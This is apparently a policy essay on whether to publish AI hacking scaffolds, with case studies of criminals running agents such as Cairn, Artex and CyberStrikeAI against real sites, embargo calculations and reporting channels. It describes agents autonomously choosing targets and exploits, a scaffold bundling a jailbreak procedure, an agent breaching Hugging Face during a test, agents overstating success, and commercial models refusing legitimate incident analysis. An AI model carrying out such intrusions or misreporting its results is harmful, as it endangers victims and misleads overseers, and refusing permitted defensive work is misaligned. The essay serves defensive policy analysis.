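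Most of the older dispute concerned three tools. H. D. Moore released Metasploit in 2003. It packages attacks on known flaws in a common form, so a user can choose a flaw and what should happen after the break-in, then run the attack without writing it. Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz in 2011. It extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer, so an intruder who controls one machine can often log in to others. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product dating from 2012, imitates the way hackers break into a network and move around inside it. Real attackers, including state-sponsored groups, have widely used pirated copies, according to *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident* (Martin, 2026).

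Supporters of publication argue that defenders need to practise against realistic attacks, and that most of them could never build the tools themselves. Skilled attackers can, so supporters think secrecy would mainly hurt defenders. A well-known tool is also easier to detect than a private one, because security companies can study it and write detection rules. Releasing a working tool can also persuade a company to address a flaw it has dismissed. Before releasing Mimikatz, Delpy told Microsoft about the passwords Windows kept in memory, and Microsoft replied that this was not a real flaw, since an attacker would already need control of the computer. Two years after the release, Microsoft gave administrators a way to stop Windows from keeping those passwords in memory.

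Critics reply that writing a good attack tool takes months of skilled work, and that a free one saves criminals that work. Criminals also benefit when the author fixes bugs in the tool. When many groups use the same tool, investigators find it harder to tell who is behind an attack. Critics add that the benefits and harms fall on different people. A bank with its own security team can use Cobalt Strike to test its defences, while a small hospital without one encounters the tool only when it is attacked. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through company networks using code based on Mimikatz and attack code leaked from the American government. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

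Mimikatz is probably the closest of the three to a scaffolding technique, because Microsoft, which could have acted, at first regarded its product as working properly. Its history supports arguments both for and against publication. Publishing the tool got a response from Microsoft that a private report had not, but it also helped some very destructive attackers. Selling only to approved customers may not avoid the choice, since attackers got copies of Cobalt Strike anyway.

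### Which attackers reuse open tools

In 2020 Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, studied how much attackers relied on these tools. He searched malware samples and published investigations for traces of 129 open-source attack tools, then mapped each tool to the groups that had used it, which included both ordinary criminals and state-backed groups. Attackers had most often adopted code libraries for hiding a program inside another program's memory, and tools for controlling a computer remotely. Mimikatz dominated among tools for moving from one machine to another.

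Litvak found that attackers made little use of open tools built to steal saved passwords from browsers and similar programs. He thought this was because the criminal underground already sold better ones, in which case withholding the open versions would have achieved very little. He also found that attackers seldom used complicated tools that took real understanding to operate, even when these were clearly powerful. This suggests that some attackers depend on having something easy to use.

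Litvak therefore suggested that authors make their tools harder to use, or leave unusual values in the code that defenders can look for. For example, Mimikatz can forge a login pass that lasts ten years by default, which is conspicuously long. Scaffold developers could try something similar, but both measures are probably weaker than they were in 2020, because a coding agent can now explain a complicated program to a beginner and remove a telltale value.

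The map covers only detected attacks in which the tool left traces. It shows which tools attackers used, but not what they would have done if those tools had stayed private.

### HexStrike AI and claims on criminal forums

In September 2025 The Hacker News, a security news site, reported on HexStrike AI, a newly released open-source platform that connected AI agents to more than 150 existing security tools. The platform's website described it as a way to speed up authorised testing, paid searches for flaws, and hacking competitions. It had dozens of specialised agents for jobs such as analysing flaws and developing attacks, and it could automatically retry failed attacks.

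Check Point, a security company, found people on criminal forums discussing how to use HexStrike AI against three flaws that the software company Citrix had disclosed the week before. Some said they had succeeded, and some offered other criminals a list of servers that appeared vulnerable. Check Point called this "a pivotal moment", although it acknowledged that the tool's rapid misuse was a claim.

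Nobody in that account identified a victim or examined an attack. Sellers on criminal forums have good reason to exaggerate, and they can list vulnerable-looking servers just by running a scan. The posts are decent evidence that criminals noticed a defensive tool within days and wanted to use it. Axios' *AI is about to supercharge cyberattacks* (2025) reported in October that Google had also seen malicious hackers trying to use legitimate AI hacking tools, but neither report shows that the tools worked for them.

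### One operator, DeepSeek and Hermes Agent

There is much better evidence for a case from May 2026, because the attacker's own agent exposed it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a server where an agent told to share some files had shared its operator's whole home directory. The directory held attack programs, lists of targets, passwords for AI services and logs of the agent's actions.

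The operator, a Chinese speaker, was running a DeepSeek model inside Hermes Agent, an open general-purpose scaffold. Hermes Agent supplied a command line, stored procedures and a connection to the messaging app Telegram, through which the operator gave orders. DeepSeek chose the targets and wrote the code. In the one session that Unit 42 reconstructed, the agent worked as follows, with no recorded human input after the initial task:

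1. It picked a severe flaw that was already public, downloaded attack code that someone else had published, and found 84 servers running the affected program. One looked vulnerable, but its settings blocked the attack.
2. It decided that the program was not worth more effort, surveyed ten other families of products, and looked for recent attack code that was popular on the code-sharing site GitHub.
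3. It settled on a product with about 647,000 servers visible online, some 25,000 of them in China. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese ones, checked roughly 40, and found three running vulnerable versions.
4. It failed to break into any of them, because the attack needed a form that anyone could open and theirs required a login. A scan of more than 50 others found no suitable form either.

The operator had more success with manual attacks than with the agent. In separate campaigns using ordinary scanners and scripts, they stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers. The confirmed damage in this case came from these older methods, though this isn't a fair test of the agent because the manual attacks used different flaws.

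Unit 42 nevertheless concluded that the agent had narrowly failed and that it had done hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. The first conclusion is reasonable, because the attack would have worked on servers with laxer settings. The estimate of hours saved seems generous for a search that checked about 40 addresses, and Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such attacks. The agent did recover from a dead end and choose a new plan, which a fixed script could not have done.

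The operator got the published scaffold for free, and the agent then got its attack code the same way. The agent used the code's popularity to decide which flaw to try. Publishing a better hacking scaffold therefore also makes published attacks easier to use.

The operator had also set up tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, but made limited use of them. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign. The open scaffold had no such safeguards and came with a procedure for jailbreaking models.

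### Cairn

Cairn, a free program that coordinates several agents, is the clearest case so far of attackers succeeding with an open scaffold. Its user describes a starting point and a goal. The agents then record what they discover as "facts" and what they plan to try as "intents" on a shared board, so each agent can build on what the others find. A person can also add hints.

Nothing in this design is specific to hacking. *Inside Cairn* (2026), a report by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, describes Cairn as a general engine for solving problems one step at a time. Cairn's author also wrote on social media that it "was not designed for hacking attacks". A tool can be very good at hacking even if its author did not design it for that, so a finder who wants to know whether a general scaffold is dangerous has to test it on dangerous tasks.

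Fagerland found the attackers because they had left Cairn's control panels open on the internet. He identified more than 20 panels that were probably malicious. Fourteen seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking group or individual, with over 1,100 attack projects, mostly against online shops and other businesses in the United States, Japan and Australia.

Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), reprinted with fuller text in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), reported that a hacker had used AI agents to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites from 25 September to mid-October, using what appeared to be a mixture of DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. A successful break-in typically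 took about 23 hours.

Fagerland estimated that the model use cost about $5,000. That gives the following:

- about $4 for each site the agents tried, close to the $5 a project that Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports from NorForge;
- a success rate of roughly 8%, or one site in twelve;
- about $50 for each site they broke into.

At those prices, a hacker can afford to fail most of the time. The figure doesn't include servers, the hacker's own time, or what the hacker earned.

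These were real attacks, but the break-ins counted in "100 companies breached" varied widely in seriousness. Reuters identified the victims by examining the Cairn records itself. The home appliance maker SharkNinja confirmed an attack on a separate site that held only product support information. The farm machinery maker Deere said it had dealt with the incident and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a site that a supplier ran for it, and two smaller businesses confirmed that hackers had got in. Most of the others did not reply, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. For the companies that did not reply, the evidence is largely the agents' own record of their success, and agents sometimes overstate what they have done.

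At least some of the attacks took skill. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems, found a control panel, and spent hours working out how to make it run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost thirty years, said this was beyond a beginner who only runs other people's scripts.

Other investigators found Cairn independently. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three groups using it. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes another campaign. Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* that the Chinese-speaking attackers in that campaign got access to, or data from, 10 of at least 19 organisations.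 That success rate is far higher than one in twelve, but the attackers chose different targets and may have counted success differently.

### The attacks of November 2026

By November, Cairn was one of several such programs in criminal use. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, collected the main reports on Cairn and on Artex, another free scaffold for attacks:

| Tool | Investigator | What the investigator reported |
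|---|---|---|
| Artex | FBI | Attacks on organisations worldwide, some going from first targeting to high-level access in under three hours |
| Artex | CrowdStrike | One group targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days |
| Artex | Amazon | Attackers stole passwords for AI services, then used those services to power more attacks |
| Cairn | Palo Alto Networks | 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September |
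| Cairn | Google | An intrusion in the American aerospace sector |

The 200 organisations CrowdStrike reported were targets, so the number of victims may be far smaller. Together, the reports are still much stronger evidence than the forum posts about HexStrike AI, because several companies and a police agency had examined actual intrusions. John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that firms that help attack victims were at capacity and some were turning cases away.

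The AI services in Amazon's report are relevant to whether cost restrains criminals. A scaffold that makes many attempts uses a lot of computing power, but the bill won't restrain criminals who can steal the service.

The attacks are mostly familiar. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on 1 December with agencies from other countries. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) notes that Switzerland, Italy and Germany put out similar alerts, and that all of them describe known kinds of attack that now move faster and reach further. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also found agents using standard tools and leaving distinctive traces. Hultquist thought that autonomous attacks produced a lot of noticeable activity and could be easier to detect. But detection may not matter to a thief who finishes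 within three hours.

Officials worry most that more people can now carry out attacks. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes Artex as automating hacking even for people with minimal computer skills. If that description is right, Artex does what critics of Metasploit feared, on a larger scale. Metasploit users still had to choose an attack and understand why it had failed, but these scaffolds do much of that for them.

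Sabin cautions against blaming AI for everything that went wrong that month. Many large organisations had outages with no clear evidence of an AI attack, and an attack that put malware on about 178 major websites apparently did not involve AI.

### Withdrawing CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI was another open-source scaffold for penetration testing. Its instructions limited its use to systems that people owned or had permission to test, but attackers ignored this. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered its use in a campaign against Japan. In November, the security company Kaspersky described attacks on schools and other educational organisations in Africa and Latin America, in which intruders used CyberStrikeAI to go from exploring a network to controlling all of it.

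ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, had bought CyberStrikeAI in late September. At the end of November it stopped offering the open version and took it off GitHub. By then, other users had made more than 1,300 forks, or copies under their own control, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Some forks stayed online, and ThreatBook could only warn people not to trust them.

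An author who takes down the original project can't recall the copies. Even if somebody removed 99% of those 1,300 forks, 13 would be left, and anyone could copy them again. The total number of copies is unknown because people can also download a project without creating a public fork.

Withdrawal does some good. ThreatBook will no longer improve the open version for attackers, and a beginner is less likely to come across it or to know which copy is safe. Litvak's finding that attackers avoided awkward tools suggests that a little inconvenience stops some people. But legitimate users are the most likely to obey a withdrawal, so they lose a tool that criminals keep. ThreatBook may well have acted because of the abuse, but it could also gain some of those users as customers for CyberStrikeAI Pro, the product that replaced the open version.

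A commercial seller keeps somewhat more control. In December 2026 Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, cancelled every licence after a security incident and issued a new version that rejects the old licences. Martin does not report how this affected pirated copies, and a copy altered to run without a licence would presumably keep working. Taking down attackers' servers has achieved more. In 2024 a British-led police operation gave internet companies a list of 690 addresses linked to illegal copies of Cobalt Strike, and the companies took 593 of them offline. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see in use had fallen by 80% over two years. That took court orders, several police forces and years of work, and it was only possible because Cobalt Strike runs from servers that investigators can find on the internet. Attackers who lock their control panels will be harder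 to find than those Fagerland watched.

The important decision for a finder therefore comes before release. The damage from a release may also grow over time because, unlike Metasploit, a published scaffold can become more dangerous without being changed, when its users connect it to a better model.

### What defenders get from open tools

The case for publication is strongest when a tool helps to repair the flaws it finds. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to produce systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 a task. Several of the teams released their systems to the public, according to Slashdot's *AI Is Reshaping Hacking. No One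 Agrees How Fast*.

An attacker could also run these systems, ignore the patches and use the flaws they find. But the attacker would still have to turn each flaw into a working attack, whereas maintainers receive something close to a finished patch. Once a maintainer applies the patch and users update, no attacker can exploit the flaw. AISLE's free scanner also favours defenders, since it looks for flaws in source code and doesn't attack anything.

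Cairn and Artex are much closer to the other end. A company can run one against its own website to learn how a criminal would get in, and Fagerland found a considerable number of apparently legitimate testers doing this for clients. (They had also left their panels open, which put the clients' secrets at risk.) But the tools mainly produce successful break-ins, which a criminal can use immediately, while a defender still has to work out a repair. A finder who has some choice about the form of a release could, for example, publish a version that reviews source code and proposes fixes, and withhold the part that attacks live systems.

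The benefits of these tools are harder to measure than the harms. A break-in has a victim and sometimes leaves a log, but if a company tests itself with Cairn, fixes a weakness and is never attacked, nobody writes a report. The published evidence therefore probably understates the benefits of open tools, though nobody knows by how much.

### Would the attacks have happened anyway?

None of these cases shows what the attackers would have done without the published tool. Suppose a hacker uses Cairn to break into 100 sites. Fagerland would have seen the same open panels whether the hacker could have broken into 90 of those sites with an ordinary coding agent or only 10, but publishing Cairn led to 10 extra break-ins in the first case and 90 in the second.

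There is some evidence for the less worrying possibility. Satter (2026), in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*, describes a group that used Cursor, an ordinary commercial coding assistant, and told it they were running legitimate tests. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) gives one researcher's estimate that AI made them 30% to 50% faster, which is useful but not transformative. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* covers a novice in Ethiopia who got into 14 organisations with Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard coding agents and needed no special attack scaffold.

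Agents were also cheap enough to use in bulk before Cairn. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (January 2026) described tests by the security companies Wiz and Irregular, in which agents completed difficult hacking exercises for under $50 in model fees. The companies estimated that people would have charged close to $100,000 for the same work. The match with Fagerland's $50 is partly a coincidence, because exercises have a known solution and live websites may not.

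Better models may also explain the attacks. The experts in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) attribute the growth largely to them. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had described three simultaneous changes: open-weight models were catching up with restricted ones, underground markets were selling jailbroken models and hacking services, and criminals were getting used to working with AI. If those changes are the main cause, attacks would have risen in the autumn even without the release of Cairn or Artex.

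On the other hand, criminals who could have used a plain coding agent chose to install Cairn, Artex or CyberStrikeAI, presumably for a reason. In a ransomware case described in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker claimed to investigators to have used frontier models inside scaffolds built for attacks. The investigators confirmed the break-in, but the attacker made the claim about scaffolds during ransom negotiations and had a strong reason to sound formidable. Italy's cyber agency went further and said that such tools let even poorly organised attackers reach a level of effectiveness that used to require skilled staff. The case of the novice with 14 victims suggests that ordinary agents can do some of that too. A scaffold like Cairn may add scale, because one person can start more than a thousand attacks and leave them to run.

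An evaluator could test part of the question by running Cairn and a plain coding agent against copies of real websites at equal cost and comparing the results. That would not show how many people attacked somebody only because the tool was free and easy to find. CyberStrikeAI's withdrawal might help with that, if investigators track the groups that were using it. If those groups keep attacking at the same rate with Artex or Cairn, one more published tool probably made little difference to them. A clear drop in their attacks would suggest that it did make a difference.

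## Does private reporting help when nobody can patch the problem?

A finder can't take back a published scaffold, which is a reason to delay publishing it. But a delay only helps if somebody uses it. The maker of a flawed program uses the time to write a patch. A lab, an evaluator or a likely victim can also act on a private report about a scaffold, but none of them can make the technique stop working.

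### Who gains more from publication?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought that computer security's lessons about disclosure might hold only for software flaws. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both sides relied on those lessons. OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, and its critics drew on the same field to argue for openness. Two master's students also built their own version of GPT-2 to show that delay was futile.

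In their framework, publication helps attackers and defenders by different amounts, and the balance depends on the following:

- whether each group would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it or hearing of it from others
- whether each group has the skill and resources to use it
- how many more people would work on a defence once they knew of the problem
- whether an effective defence exists
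- how cheaply and completely that defence can spread.

The people who gain most from a disclosure are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A paper that describes an idea mostly helps fairly skilled readers, while ready-to-run code lets beginners use it too.

Software flaws do well on these tests. A maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers could also often have found the flaw themselves. Mechanical locks do badly. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's locks with a system that had no master key.

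Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI research is less like software flaws than people assumed, and the first of their three reasons was that AI misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. This reason applies only partly to hacking scaffolds because they attack computers, which can be patched, although patching one flaw doesn't stop a scaffold from finding the next.

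Their second reason was that detection has limits. Grover, a model that wrote fake news, came with a detector, but the articles that got past the detector were harder to catch afterwards. Detecting fake voices might also require monitoring phone calls. Detection is easier when a scaffold uses a lab's hosted model, because every request passes through the lab's computers. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, nobody else sees the requests.

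The third reason was that few people outside AI research could have had the original insights, and that the defenders, often large technology companies, were the most likely to have them independently. This reason has weakened the most. Christiano's examples of agent methods that several people found separately were already evidence against it, and anyone with a coding agent can now build and test a scaffold. Some of the search needs no human insight. *Mingbird* (2026), a study of scaffolds for small open-weight models, lists four tools (ADAS, AFlow, GPTSwarm and DSPy) that search for or optimise scaffold designs automatically. The reason may still hold for highly specialised scaffolds.

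Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. That still seems right for a very good hacking scaffold, mainly because beginners would gain a lot and no central fix exists. Their reasoning fits biology even better, since some viruses have no vaccine and developing one takes a long time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours the attacker.

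Finders often argue that their own restraint is pointless because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to disregard this argument and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is a good way to design a shared norm, since otherwise each finder can use the others as an excuse. But while no such norm exists, a finder who ignores what others are about to publish will overestimate what an embargo can achieve.

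### What a lab can do

A lab that receives the scaffold can take four kinds of action:

1. It can repeat its safety tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, under which signatories must test with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, including scaffolds, and match the abilities of likely misusers. A better scaffold from outside changes what counts as state of the art.
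2. It can revise its risk rating. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories update a model's risk report when they have good reason to think that the case for its safety no longer holds. Their grounds can include new tools for the model, or developments suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. They then have five business days from confirming the update to give it to the EU's AI Office.
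3. It can look for customers who use the model in the same way, and investigate or ban them. An attacker who found the technique independently may use quite different prompts, so the lab would need to look for the pattern of actions as well as the wording.
4. It can restrict access. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes filters that block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions for trusted users. The European code also allows for withdrawing a model altogether.

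How much the second action matters depends on how close the model already was to a threshold. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum discussion of Anthropic's 2024 policy, an employee acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in the company's tests but said the models were far enough below the thresholds that this didn't change the conclusion. A model near a threshold lacks that margin, so the same report would be much more valuable in that case.

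The finder may never learn which of these the lab did. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account.

If the technique also works on an open-weight model, the lab that made the model can re-test it and use the result when deciding whether to release the next one, but it can't monitor or restrict the copies people already have. A lab with a closed model can do all of these things, but attackers may switch to another model, which may take little work. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for research on automated penetration testing, recommends that such scaffolds run models from several companies through one interface so that researchers can compare them. The same interface would make it easier for an attacker to switch models.

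The technique may also work when moved to another model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites an experiment in which one scaffold's improvements carried over to four families of models. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools 3.3 and connecting code 2.2, while the new system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. The gains are modest and come from ordinary work, but the results suggest that a scaffold's structure transfers more easily than its wording.

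Attackers lose some capability by switching to open-weight models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far through the attack.

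A lab's restrictions can still deny attackers the strongest models for some months, even when a scaffold works with any model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore goes slightly too far in agreeing with Western intelligence agencies that nobody can now keep powerful hacking capabilities away from malicious users. The month after Uren's article, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model whose maker was about to release its parameters. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the latest closed models, though Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that it did better than GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's maker also recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips, which few small criminal groups own.

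### What evaluators and defenders can do

A private report can help an evaluator even when nobody can patch the problem. The evaluator can rerun its tests with the new scaffold, correct its published estimates and warn governments. The correction can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of a set of real software bugs with light elicitation and 62.2% with more thorough elicitation.

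Open-weight models are easier to test because evaluators can download them without asking the maker. The AI Security Institute said its tests probably underestimated these models slightly, because it had not tried to find the best scaffold for each. If a new scaffold helped weaker models more than strong ones, as some earlier experiments suggest can happen, the real gap between open-weight models and stronger ones would be shorter than four to seven months. Defenders relying on that gap to prepare would need to know, even though nobody could take the models back.

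Defenders include the organisations that attackers might target, their software vendors, and the security companies that protect them. Defenders can test their own systems with the scaffold and write rules to detect it, as they do with other attack tools. These protections work whichever model the attacker uses, so they matter most once the technique works on open-weight models.

Private reporting is difficult when so many defenders need to be told. A general hacking scaffold threatens far more organisations than the 100 or so included in the PHP embargo, and even that embargo leaked. ORF Middle East, a research institute, has similarly complained that the makers of the strongest American hacking models offer them to a few hundred approved organisations without being able to predict who will be attacked next. An embargo on a scaffold would have the same weakness.

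A finder can partly avoid this by reporting the flaws and keeping the scaffold private. Each software maker then receives a report about its own product through the usual channels, as FreeBSD did from AISLE, and its users get the patch without joining an embargo. This protects only the products the finder has time to test.

### How much time does an embargo gain?

The following calculation is illustrative, because nobody has measured how often people rediscover scaffolds. The studies of software flaws found very different rates, and we can't tell from them which one, if any, would apply to scaffolds.

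Suppose that attackers are equally likely to discover the technique on any day, at an average rate of r per day. The chance that they still lack it after t days is e^(−rt). Adding up these chances over an embargo of T days gives the average time for which the embargo keeps the technique from them:

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

If the finder publishes at once, that time is zero. The table shows the gain for embargoes of 90 and 180 days.

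| Average time until attackers rediscover it | Chance they do so within 90 days | Days gained by a 90-day embargo | Days gained by a 180-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 88 | 171 |
| 1 year | 22% | 80 | 142 |
| 180 days | 39% | 71 | 114 |
| 60 days | 78% | 47 | 57 |
| 14 days | over 99% | 14 | 14 |

If attackers would take an average of five years to learn a technique without publication, a 90-day embargo gives the people told privately almost the full 90 days before attackers have it. If the average is 60 days, the embargo still gives them 47 days, which may be enough for an evaluator to repeat its tests. In that case, doubling the embargo adds only ten more days, while everyone outside it waits another 90 days for the information.

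The weakest assumption is that the rate stays steady. A new model could suddenly enable many people to make the discovery, as happened with the PHP flaws. A leak would also end the gain immediately.

In another respect, the formula underestimates the embargo's value, because it assumes that value ends when the first attacker discovers the technique. An intelligence agency that found the technique might keep it secret, and the embargo would then still protect people from ordinary criminals. The embargo's remaining value therefore depends a good deal on how readily attackers share what they know, which is one of the factors in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

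*Cochise* raises the possibility that later models may no longer need today's security scaffolds. If so, a technique might be worth keeping secret for only a few months, and the finder's warning would be most useful to whoever is testing the next model.

### Somebody has to use the time

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled a closely related problem, in which a lab gives chosen defenders early access to a powerful model before releasing it to everyone. The head start works only if the defenders have their protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate μ and attackers succeed at an average rate r, the chance that the defenders are first is:

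μ / (μ + r) × (1 − e^(−(μ + r)T))

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and the head start lasts a year. The defenders have about an 11% chance of finishing in time. Even an unlimited head start would hardly help, because attackers are eight times as fast, which limits the defenders' chance to one in nine.

The same formula can be applied to a scaffold under a 90-day embargo, again with made-up numbers:

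| Average time the recipient needs | Attackers need 5 years on average | Attackers need 60 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 94% | 66% |
| 1 year | 21% | 12% |

In this example, the recipient's speed matters more than the attackers'. A recipient that needs a year will probably miss the deadline even if attackers are very unlikely to find the technique. An evaluator with its tests ready might well manage in 30 days, but a hospital that has to replace old servers probably couldn't. The formula treats protection as a single event, whereas real defenders improve their security gradually and get some benefit from partial progress.

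The little evidence that exists suggests that finders often withhold material without anyone using the delay to reduce the risk. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers about AI agents for hacking. Three research teams had contacted the model's maker about dangerous capabilities they had observed. Half of the papers came with code or prompts. In each half, only four papers (15%) involved a specific protective step, such as reporting a flaw, controlling who got the material, or giving defenders advice about AI attacks. Teams that withheld their material were therefore no more likely to have taken such a step.

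### What people lose by waiting

An embargo also delays people who would have used the information well. Evaluators who haven't heard of the technique will keep testing new models with weaker scaffolds, and a lab may release one of those models based on their results. Companies that would have upgraded their security sooner have no reason to do so.

Commey shows that secrecy can delay defenders more than attackers. Suppose skilled attackers take 60 days on average to find a technique, and small defenders, who have less time to look, take a year. After 90 days of secrecy, the attackers have a 78% chance of having found it and the defenders have a 22% chance. Immediate publication would have raised both chances to 100%, a gain of 22 percentage points for the attackers and 78 for the defenders.

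But beginners who would never have built the scaffold gain the full 100 points from publication. After Cairn and Artex, a finder has to take this group seriously. An embargo may be worthwhile if most of the expected harm comes from beginners, even though skilled attackers already have the technique. If a few capable groups account for most of the harm, the embargo mainly withholds information from their victims.

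A lab's response to a private report can harm defenders too. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. According to Commey's account, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Those refusals weren't a response to a report about a scaffold, but a lab that tightened its filters after receiving one could cause the same problem. Attackers could get around the filters by switching to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did.

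### When private reporting helps, does nothing or does harm

Private reporting helps when the recipient can do something useful before attackers are likely to find the technique. It helps most clearly when a scaffold pushes a closed model towards a danger threshold shortly before release, because the lab can still change its plans and an evaluator can check the result. It also helps when a technique depends on one company's service, since the company can restrict the feature the technique uses. If the technique also works on open-weight models, the report has to reach evaluators or defenders to do much good, because a report to one closed lab would protect people only from attackers who need that lab's model.

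Private reporting does nothing when the recipient files the report and changes nothing, or when the technique is already common among the people most likely to misuse it, as is usually true of a small improvement on a public scaffold. An embargo may still look responsible to outsiders in these cases, so before agreeing to one, it is worth asking recipients what they intend to do and how long it will take.

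Private reporting does harm when attackers already have the technique and the delay keeps defenders from learning about it, when a leak reaches criminals before most defenders know about it, or when a lab builds the technique into its own product. Most of the harm comes from waiting. A finder who sends the scaffold to an evaluator one day and publishes a general warning the next gives up very little secrecy, and the evaluator can start work at once. Each further week of silence needs a specific justification, such as a test under way or a patch that is nearly ready.

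## Where can an outsider report such a finding today?

No lab, evaluator or government body appears to run a public channel designed for reporting scaffolding techniques. Most existing channels accept reports of defects in a company's own systems, jailbreaks, or harm that has already happened. Some recipients would probably read a report about a scaffold anyway, but the channels' terms suit other problems and can limit what the finder may publish later.

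### The FLARE-AI survey

FLARE-AI, a 2026 project by Longpre and colleagues, gives the fullest account of existing channels. The team compared 12 reporting systems and built a form to connect them. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The experts were mostly in North America and Europe and included 14 academics, nine people from AI developers and four from coordination bodies.

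| Reporting system | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Allows public disclosure | Shares or coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne form) | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI reward programme) | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | Safety incidents | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd form) | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
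| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | Incidents | No | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards | No | Yes | No |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bounty platform | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | Yes | Yes | No |
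| AIAAIC, a public repository of AI harms | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | No | Yes | No |
| OECD framework | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | No | Yes | Yes |

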